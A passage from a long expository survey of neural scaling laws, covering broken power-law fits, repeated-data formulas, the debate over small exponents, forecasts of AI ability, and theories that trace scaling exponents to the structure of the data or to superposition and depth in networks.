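Some measures of performance don't follow a single power law at all. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one join, or "break", it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or error rate and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data. The floor is a, and b is the coefficient. The exponent is c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper.

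Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on held-out data, and it extrapolated best on 50 of 72 image-recognition tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares it with a simpler power law for predicting accuracy on standard tests, at up to 6.7 times the fitted compute. Both had an average error below 3 percentage points, but the simpler law was slightly more accurate.

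More importantly, no curve fit can predict a change that has no measurable effect on the data being fitted. With c₁ = 0.1 and f = 0.1, the part of the curve above the floor is 21% lower at ten times d than the original power law would give. At half of d, the last factor in the formula changes the curve by only about 0.001%, which no experiment could detect, so someone with data only up to that point would have no warning of the drop.

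Caballero and colleagues studied a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its performance curve had a sharp break at around 415 training examples, where it began to improve much faster. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated noise-free data, as if they had repeated each run infinitely many times, they still needed points up to 415. Better measurements therefore can't replace knowing where the break is. If there is another sharp break far beyond the data, no current method can predict the curve after it.

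*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several variables at once, including model size, data, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula extrapolated best on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. Its typical error on the loss of Hoffmann's original runs was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for Hoffmann's formula.

The full formula has built-in assumptions about how training behaves, for example that too high a learning rate eventually makes the loss rise. The researchers also tested stripped-down versions that can match any smooth curve just as well if they have enough breaks. These usually extrapolated worse, so the full formula's success isn't only due to having more constants to adjust. Like the 2022 version, it can extrapolate past a break only when some of the fitted runs are close to it.

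### Repeated data and new recipes

Hoffmann's formula assumes that every token is new. Developers who run short of text train on the same text several times, and each pass teaches the model less. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues allowed for this by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number:

D_eff = U + U·r·(1 − e^(−R/r))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and r is a fitted constant. If r were 10, four passes in total would be equivalent to training once on about 3.6U different tokens, and 64 passes to only about 11U.

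In this formula, the benefit of repeating data can shrink to nothing, but the formula can't describe *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training text and its loss on new text rises. The unified formula can describe overfitting, and Caballero and colleagues report that its typical extrapolation error on runs with repeated data is 0.8%, compared with about 6% for the 2023 formula.

Another formula for repeated data was less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits its law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and tests it on models with 60 to 600 million, with up to 64 passes through the data. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for fitting. An 8% error is 40 times Marin's and would be too large for forecasting the loss of an expensive run, although the test covers a very wide range of conditions and the paper describes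 the result as a clean transfer.

A fit can also fail when the balance between model size and data changes, because runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters can't separate the two effects, as the last section explained. The algebra is clearest when the two exponents are equal. With k tokens per parameter, D = kN, and Hoffmann's size and data terms merge into one:

A/N^α + B/(kN)^α = (A + B/k^α)/N^α

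The runs determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* identifies this as a practical problem because the actual exponents are nearly equal. Developers can avoid it by including several tokens-per-parameter ratios in the small runs.

Developers have no comparable remedy for a new network design, training method or mix of text, so they have to train new small models to find out how the curve has changed. This is why a good forecast for one Marin recipe gave little assurance about the project's mixture-of-experts model.

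### Do small exponents mean a wall?

Even a perfectly reliable scaling law might predict that further progress is too expensive. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) argues this by comparing language models with physics simulations.

Researchers usually know how the error in a physics simulation falls as they use more resources. In Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer from random samples, the error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so the exponent is 0.5. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. Kaplan's exponents for language models were all below 0.1. Coveney and Succi round up to 0.1, and with that exponent, cutting the error tenfold takes 10 billion times the resources. They conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

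They also cite two large models from 2025. In their judgment, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 brought no substantial gains in mathematics or science, although it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with 2 trillion parameters, seemed weak for its size.

The arithmetic is right, but Kaplan's exponents come from formulas with no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 for compute when they leave out the floor. With Hoffmann's constants, the loss above the floor falls with an exponent of about 0.154, so halving that part takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million times. A tenfold reduction would still take about 3 million times the compute, so the argument is weaker with the corrected exponent but still holds.

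A bigger problem is that loss is not an error rate for scientific answers. Coveney and Succi acknowledge this, calling loss a "pseudo-metric" and noting that slightly mispredicting a word often doesn't matter, especially in reasoning that the model can revise. Small reductions in loss have also come with large gains in ability, as from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Forethought estimates that each new model used about 70 times the compute of the one before. By Kaplan's exponent, that would lower the loss by only about 19% each time.

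Later results contradict the conclusion about reliability, at least in mathematics, which has very strict standards of correctness. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. In September it also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. The writer Benjamin Todd reviews these results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

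Coveney and Succi could fairly reply that their calculation excluded reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. But that exclusion makes the wall much less important, because developers have found other ways to use compute, including the repeated attempts described in the last section. If a model solves a problem only once in 100 tries on average, 500 independent tries have a 99% chance of producing at least one solution, which is useful if someone can check the model's work. Pretraining hasn't stalled either. The loss on OpenAI's code sample, described in the first section, fell faster in 2026 than before.

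### Forecasts of ability

Loss is an average over every token in a text, while an ability may depend on only a few of them. On a multiple-choice question, a model might raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 25% and still score nothing because it gives a wrong answer a probability of 30%. Its score jumps once the right answer becomes more probable than the wrong one. Marin found that scores on its tests stayed near chance below about 10²¹ operations, while the probabilities of the right answers improved smoothly.

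Developers therefore try to forecast abilities in two steps. They predict those probabilities from compute, then use them to predict test scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that average loss is a poor basis for such forecasts because it discards information about individual tokens.

OpenAI had partial success predicting GPT-4's performance. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast the share of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On a separate test called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted the wrong direction.

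Most public forecasters of AI ability look at recent progress to estimate what models will do by a certain date, without using a scaling law. Todd compared many of these forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly all the forecasters had underestimated progress.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
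| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | One apparently solved in September 2026 |
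| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but he did not expect a score of 97% until 2030. The general public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less.

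Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

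A single acceleration could have caused most of these misses, so they are not independent. They show that forecasters underestimated progress in this period, but not that forecasters always will. Scaling laws don't predict dates, so the misses are not evidence against them.

### Compared with the climate record

Scientists had to wait decades to judge the 17 climate projections in the third section, which all cover one planet and a period that cannot be rerun. AI developers can test a scaling law in weeks or months and repeat the test. Marin, for instance, trained some of its larger models several times from different random starting points, which shows how much of an error is due to chance.

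The best loss forecasts also score higher than the climate projections on Hausfather's skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of predicting no change. By Besiroglu's refit, the loss should fall by about 0.38 between a run 300 times smaller than Marin's and the full-sized run. An error of 0.2% of the total loss is about 0.004, which gives a skill score of roughly 0.99, compared with an average of 0.69 for the climate projections. The comparison favors AI developers because they chose the conditions of their test, while climate scientists had to estimate future emissions and work from noisy temperature records.

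Climate projections all describe the same system. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared today as it did in 1970, so a successful test of the physics then is still evidence for it now. AI developers, however, keep changing the system they are forecasting. Forethought cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. A curve fitted to last year's training methods would therefore predict too high a loss for this year's. Each new set of methods needs its own fit, so past successes mainly support the procedure of fitting a curve to small runs and extrapolating, not any particular curve.

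## Do scaling laws come from the structure of the data?

If the exponent of a scaling law came from the data, developers could change their training methods and still know how fast the loss would fall with scale. A better method would lower the coefficient without changing the exponent. Some measurements fit this idea. In tests by Hestness and colleagues, better network designs did not raise the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found nearly the same exponent for transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The losses of the two designs differed by a roughly constant factor.

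Several theories derive the power law from a regularity in the data, while others attribute it to the network and its training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three explanations and says the causes of scaling are poorly understood.

### Dividing the data into smaller pieces

Suppose a model has to learn how temperature varies across a map. It could divide the map into small squares and store one temperature for each. If the map is one unit on each side and the squares have side s, the model needs N = 1/s² squares. In d dimensions, it needs N = 1/s^d cells. The error within a cell is roughly proportional to s, so the squared error is roughly proportional to s², which equals N^(−2/d).

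The model does better if it also stores how the temperature slopes within each square. The error is then proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. Many neural networks compute functions made of flat, tilted pieces like these, so Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, predict that

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

They show that a language model's loss should fall towards its floor with the same exponent.

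On a two-dimensional map, using four times as many pieces halves s and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. With 50 dimensions, the same improvement takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many pieces. This would explain why language models have such small exponents and why their power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes, since even a modest change in resolution requires increasing model size by many orders of magnitude.

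The relevant d is the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. A wire hanging in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it takes three coordinates to locate a point on it in the room. Mathematicians call such a smooth shape a *manifold*. Similarly, a small colour photograph may consist of 3,072 numbers, but real photographs make up only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of those numbers.

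The theory is testable because researchers can measure d without looking at the loss. For each input, Sharma and Kaplan treated the values in a trained network's last hidden layer as the coordinates of a point, then compared the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, a quarter of the points on a surface, and a fraction 1/2^d of the points in d dimensions.

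They first trained networks to imitate other networks that had random weights and between 2 and 19 inputs, which let them control the dimension. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. Two less obvious predictions also held. Scoring errors by their pth power instead of their square changed the exponent to 2p/d. When the target was the sum of two separate functions, one with three inputs and one with six, the exponent depended only on the six-input function, as the theory predicts for a network that can learn the parts separately. A small image classifier also matched the formula.

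The theory did less well on language. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2. These results are consistent with the theory, which treats 4/d as a minimum because the function to be learned may be unusually simple, but they also mean that the theory doesn't predict the exponent's actual value. The measurement is also uncertain, because the method becomes less reliable above about 20 dimensions and the tokens of a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7.

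Later scaling laws make the mismatch worse. The theory describes the loss above the floor, so Besiroglu's exponent of 0.348 is a fairer comparison than Kaplan's, which comes from a fit without a floor. Under the theory, Besiroglu's exponent implies only 11 or 12 dimensions.

### Which resource is scarce?

The same argument applies to dataset size. With D training examples spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) combined this with the result for model size and distinguished four cases.

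| What stays fixed | What grows | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| A very large model | Amount of data | Proportional to 1/d |
| A very large dataset | Model size | Proportional to 1/d |
| A small model | Amount of data, already plentiful | 1 |
| A small dataset | Width of the network, already large | 1 |

In the first two rows, the growing resource is the scarce one, and Bahri and colleagues call the scaling *resolution-limited*. In the last two rows, the growing resource is already plentiful, and the loss approaches a plateau that depends on the scarce one. They call this *variance-limited* scaling, and its exponent of 1 describes how the gap between the loss and the plateau shrinks. For data, the exponent is 1 because the variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, whatever the examples are.

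The theory predicts an exponent of 1, and Bahri and colleagues measured values close to it for several network designs and datasets. This result is of little use to developers, though, because they want to know what happens when they add more of the resource that is limiting the model. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that the two kinds of scaling are not separate regimes, because in any training run the limiting resource has an exponent that depends on the data and the model, and the other resource has an exponent of 1.

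The evidence about the bottleneck is mixed. The exponent again matched 4/d for networks that imitated random networks, but for real images Bahri and colleagues call its relation to dimension "less clear". Two of their other experiments do suggest that the exponent comes from the data. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to images strongly affected it.

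### The spectrum of the data

Data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Across photographs, for example, overall brightness varies greatly and fine texture much less. Statisticians can find the direction with the most variance, then the direction with the most of what remains, and so on. The list of these variances is the data's *spectrum*.

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, computed the spectra of a set of small photographs and of Wikipedia text that they had converted into numbers. From roughly the tenth direction on, both followed a power law:

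λᵢ ∝ 1/i^(1+α)

Here λᵢ is the variance in the ith direction. Neither spectrum had a gap between meaningful detail and noise, so there was always a little more to learn.

The scaling law comes from summing the variance a model has not yet captured. Once it has captured the first n directions, the remaining variance is the sum of 1/i^(1+α) over i > n, which is approximately n^(−α)/α. If each extra parameter or training example lets the model capture one more direction, the loss falls as N^(−α) or D^(−α), depending on whether parameters or data are scarce.

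The network matters in this theory because raw data can vary in only a limited number of directions. A photograph made of 3,072 numbers has at most 3,072. Maloney and colleagues passed photographs through a layer of random weights followed by a simple nonlinear step, which can produce any number of new features. The power law in the spectrum then continued further, but only when the nonlinear step was included. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) analyses an idealised version of such a layer and finds that its spectrum has the same exponent as the data's, apart from a logarithmic correction.

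Their theory also gives a condition under which the power law should end. They assume that the data come from a finite number of hidden features, and the loss levels off once the size of the model or the dataset exceeds that number. A fitted curve alone doesn't show where this will happen. But they didn't know the number for real text or images, so they couldn't estimate where it would happen either.

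This account is closely related to the manifold theory. Bahri and colleagues show that when a model's features vary smoothly over a d-dimensional manifold, the features' spectrum must fall at least as fast as a power law whose exponent depends on 1/d. If the spectrum falls at this minimum rate, the dimension of the data determines the scaling exponent in both theories.

### Features that change during training

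Maloney and colleagues solved a model in which the features stay random and training changes only how the model combines them. This makes the mathematics tractable, but a language model also changes its features as it trains, for example by developing internal signals for grammar.

Maloney and colleagues suggest that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, since their model reproduces the laws without it. They may be right about why a power law appears, but a forecaster also needs the exponent. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan point out in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) that theories with fixed features have predicted smaller exponents than researchers measure in networks that learn features from real data.

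To explain the gap, Bordelon and colleagues solved a simple model in which they could set how quickly the features change. Suppose the loss falls over training time with exponent r when the features are fixed. For hard tasks, where r is below 1, letting the features change raises the exponent to 2r/(1 + r), so an exponent of 0.1 becomes 0.18 and 0.5 becomes 0.67. For easier tasks, the exponent stays the same. Bordelon and colleagues consider hard tasks more typical of real data, and their experiments with small networks and image classifiers confirmed that only hard tasks benefit.

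Features that change during training raise the exponent for training time but not the one for model size, so they also change the best way to divide compute between the two. If the exponent for model size is 0.15 and r is 0.1, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.40 when features are fixed and as C^0.55 when they change. Two developers with identical data could therefore need to divide their compute differently, so the spectrum of the data cannot be the whole explanation.

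Even this model is far simpler than a language model, because training can only strengthen or weaken features that were there from the start. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) similarly notes that it is unclear how the manifold theories carry over to language models.

### Skills learned one at a time

A model's loss might also fall because it picks up more and more separate skills, such as adding numbers, closing a bracket or recalling a capital city. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, make three assumptions about these skills. A network has either learned a skill or it hasn't, it learns the most useful skills first, and the frequencies with which text calls for them follow a power law. The kth most common skill then matters for a fraction of tokens

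p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Suppose that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model with the first n skills still does badly on the tokens that need any other skill, and the sum of 1/k^(α+1) over those skills is proportional to n^(−α). This is the same sum as in the spectral theory, with skills in place of directions. The number of skills depends on the scarce resource:

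- **Model size.** If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters has room for a number of skills proportional to N. The loss above the floor is then proportional to N^(−α).
- **Data.** If a network needs some fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill, then D examples teach it every skill up to the one for which D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the loss above the floor is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

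The exponent for data is smaller than the exponent for parameters because each new skill is rarer than the last. Learning twice as many skills takes twice the parameters but more than twice the data.

Michaud and colleagues first tested this on artificial data made of 500 small puzzles. To solve each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd or even number of ones. The researchers chose how often each puzzle appeared so that α was 0.4, which gives predicted exponents of 0.4 for network size and 0.29 for data. The overall loss fell roughly as predicted, although the networks learned to solve each individual puzzle quite suddenly. The theory therefore explains how overall loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities improve abruptly.

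For language, they used Pythia, a family of open models. The loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across six model sizes, excluding a seventh, larger model that did not fit the trend. They then took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how training on each would adjust the model's parameters, assuming that tokens that need the same skill should produce similar adjustments. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the groups are skills, the size of the kth largest should fall as k^(−1.083). The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

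That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In this theory, the scaling law's exponent is the size of the measured power minus 1, so a power between 1.04 and 1.44 allows any exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan's 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34. Most tokens also became easier to predict gradually rather than suddenly as the models grew. Michaud and colleagues suggest that many skills contribute to each of these tokens, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

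The relation between the two exponents gives a cleaner test because it doesn't require identifying the skills. The table shows this test applied to the earlier fits for language models.

| Fit | Exponent for size | Exponent for data, predicted from size | Exponent for data, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann, published | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu refit | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |

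The theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the size exponent. Of these three fits, only Hoffmann's has them in that order, and it contained a fitting error. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, notes that other experiments since Kaplan's also support the required order. He adds that measured exponents vary so much between studies, and even within them, that theory probably can't account for them all.

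Linguists knew of power laws in text long before language models existed. According to *Zipf's law*, the frequency of the kth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. Dębowski proves that, under fairly broad assumptions, a law of this type leads to a scaling law for loss. The proof uses two intermediate regularities in how a text's vocabulary and information grow with its length.

Measurements of text suggest that part of this information grows as about the 0.8 power of the text's length. Putting that figure into the skill theory gives an exponent of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. As Dębowski points out, these are well above Kaplan's 0.095 and 0.076. They are closer to Hoffmann's 0.28 and 0.34, but below them. The theory predicts the rough size of the exponents from text alone, but errors this large would make a long extrapolation badly wrong.

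### Where the skills might come from

The skill theory explains one power law by assuming another. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to explain the assumed law with percolation theory, which describes the clusters that form when neighbouring points on a grid connect at random.

Each point on Brill's grid is a possible input, and two neighbouring points are connected if the same function gives the right answer for both. When connections are rare, the points form only small, separate clusters. Above a critical density of connections, one cluster extends across the whole grid. At the critical density, cluster sizes follow a power law whose exponent is the same for every grid with six or more dimensions.

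In this theory, each cluster is a skill and also a small manifold, because the model still has to learn how the answer varies within it. At the critical density, there are many clusters of very different sizes, and the skill theory can apply. Well above that density, a single cluster dominates, which corresponds to the manifold theory. The two theories would then be compatible, describing different kinds of data or different limits of the same data.

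Brill uses known results about percolation to derive α = 1 for the skills and an intrinsic dimension of 4 for each cluster. The predicted exponent for data is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, compared with 0.28 in Hoffmann's fit and 0.37 in Besiroglu's. Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data, but it could equally mean that text doesn't have the assumed structure.

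The theory's prediction for the model-size exponent is less definite. The exponent should be 1 if every parameter gives the model an independent way to adjust its function, and about 0.39 if the number of independent ways grows only with the network's width. The theory doesn't determine which case applies, so the closeness of 0.39 to the measured 0.35 is weak evidence for it.

Brill argues that real datasets are probably near the critical density because people choose data that are worth learning from. Data far below that density look random, so a model can only memorise them, while data far above it have so many dimensions that learning is very slow. The argument is plausible, but the theory doesn't require data to be near the critical density. Brill tested the predicted laws only on simulated clusters, where the results of a simple model that guesses from the nearest known point matched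 the predictions well. He left the search for such clusters in natural data to later work.

### Predicting an exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent for data from measurements of the training text. They describe their theory as the first to do this for modern language models trained on natural language.

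The theory depends on how far back a model can usefully look. The next word of a text depends strongly on the last few words and more weakly on earlier ones. The weaker the link, the more text it takes to tell it from coincidence. The *prediction horizon* is the greatest distance at which the model has seen enough text to use the link. More data lengthen the horizon, and a longer horizon lowers the loss. The derivation has three steps:

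1. Count how often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart, and compare this with what chance would give. The strength of the strongest pattern falls with distance as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann's formula.)
2. Counts from D tokens contain random errors proportional to 1/√D. A model can detect a pattern only if it is stronger than this noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to 1/√D gives a horizon proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
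3. The *conditional entropy* is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the last n tokens. It falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). Replacing n with the horizon gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Here E, the floor on the loss, is the limit of the conditional entropy. The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon well, so that the loss above the floor depends mainly on the horizon's length.

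The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained models from scratch on different amounts of each.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, decay of token correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, decay of conditional entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
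| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent in trained models, first eight dataset sizes (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

By these figures, ten times as much TinyStories text makes the horizon 3.7 times as long and cuts the loss above the floor by about 35%.

The match is much closer than any of the other theories achieved for language. It is less close when the fit includes all 12 dataset sizes for TinyStories. The exponent is then between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range of 0.172 to 0.198.

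The theory also predicts that the loss curves for all context lengths n should become one curve if the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. For both texts, they largely did. In one network, modelled on Meta's LLaMA, the TinyStories curves lined up best with a β of about 0.65 instead of 0.88. With that β, the formula gives an exponent of 0.25, but the network's loss still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

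### How much the text alone determines

Simple counting can measure β but not γ, because even a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion different three-token sequences. To measure γ, Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on as much of the text as they could and recorded how the loss fell as the context grew longer. Their central estimate of γ for WikiText uses only three context lengths.

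The prediction is not fully independent, because it uses losses from trained models to predict how loss will change with data. It is still a real test, because the curve of loss against context length is different from the curve of loss against the amount of data. Several network designs, including some that are not transformers, also gave consistent results, which suggests that γ describes the text. But a developer would have to train a model on a new text before measuring its γ.

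The theory also predicts only one of the constants a developer needs. It gives no coefficient, and no exponent for model size or compute, so it could not have produced a forecast like Marin's.

The network also matters here, because the theory rests on the assumption that it learns quickly within its horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues found support for this assumption in one of their models, at context lengths of up to 12 tokens. They expect it to fail for shallow networks and for methods with fixed features, which would then have smaller exponents. If they are right, scaling laws are universal only within a class of networks. Deep networks of many designs might share an exponent on the same text, but a design outside that class could have a larger one.

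Researchers disagree about which regularities in the data are necessary for a scaling law. Dębowski notes that his derivation doesn't require correlations between tokens to decay as a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues themselves mention experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which models trained on artificial data, such as random walks on a network of points, showed power-law scaling although the data had no explicit power law. A power law in the data may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for a scaling law.

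The largest open question is whether the result holds at the scale of commercial models. The horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while developers of the largest models train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of 100,000 or more. The exponent could change between these scales. In WikiText, correlations decay at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first rate because their horizon stayed within that range. By their formula, a longer horizon should give a different exponent. A curve fitted to the loss of the smaller runs would not show this change, but the correlations that predict it can be measured in the text before anyone trains a larger model.

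## Or are the exponents set by the network and its training?

The theories in the last section all start from some regularity in the data, usually a power law. A newer group of theories explains scaling by how networks store, process and learn information, without assuming a power law in the data. If these theories are right, two developers who train similar networks on very different texts will get scaling laws with the same exponents, and only the coefficients will differ. Forecasting would then be easier because developers would have fewer constants to fit.

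### Power laws from random walks

In the experiments mentioned in the last section, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) used data with no power law. They joined 8,192 points at random with about 50,000 links and had a program move from point to point, choosing among the links at each point with equal probability. They trained a small transformer to predict the next point in the sequence. The points have 13 links on average and few have many more, so no point appears far more often than the rest. The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Exponential fits had squared errors about 7 and 24 times as large.

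Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in steps. They started with artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, with frequencies counted from web pages. They next used text generated by small transformers, and finally the web pages themselves. All the networks in the table had two layers. The estimated floor is a rough measure of how unpredictable each dataset is.

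| Training data | Estimated floor on the loss | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | – | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from token-pair frequencies | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data still affect the exponents, since the exponent for model size falls by half as the text becomes more like real language. Barkeshli and colleagues don't identify a mechanism, but they suggest that power laws might form in the network's internal signals even when the data have none.

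### More features than dimensions

A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's *width*. The list has to record many *features*, such as which word the token is or whether the text is a recipe. We can picture each feature as a direction in m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular, but a model with a width of a few thousand may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract features. It can store them all only if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*.

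Overlap causes errors because a signal along one direction also registers faintly along others. In a network of width m, the squares of a unit vector's overlaps with m perpendicular directions add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem, so they average 1/m. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and when features far outnumber dimensions, no arrangement can make that average much smaller. At a width of 1,000, a typical overlap is about 0.03 and its square is 0.001. If the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, it is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

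In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this with a small network trained to compress 10,240 features into m numbers and then recover them. They chose how often each feature appeared and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting *weight decay*, a training setting that shrinks the network's parameters.

With little superposition, the network stored the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss depended on the total frequency of the dropped features, as in the skill theory, so the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the network stored nearly every feature, but imperfectly. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m, whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line.

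This result no longer holds if the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as 1/i^a with a above 1.5. The exponent then rises to about 2(a − 1). For tokens in real text, a is close to 1, so the result should hold if other features behave like tokens.

Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the directions for different tokens fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width. The size-dependent part of the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent inferred from Hoffmann's runs is 0.88 ± 0.06.

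The losses are better evidence than the overlaps, because random directions would also give overlaps that scale as 1/m. But the losses don't isolate the effect of width, since the wider models in these families are generally deeper too. The theory also doesn't explain why language models have strong superposition in the first place.

### Layers that average out errors

A model's *depth*, ℓ, is its number of layers, each of which adds a correction to a token's list of numbers. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the middle layers of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters changed 99.6% of tokens by similar small amounts. The exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents. If early layers handled grammar and later ones handled meaning, simple tokens should need only the early layers, but the paper found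 little sign of this. In deeper models, each middle layer made a smaller change, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ.

They propose that most layers do nearly the same job and that the model in effect averages their results. If ℓ layers estimate the same correction with independent errors, the error of the average is proportional to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, so this part of the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ.

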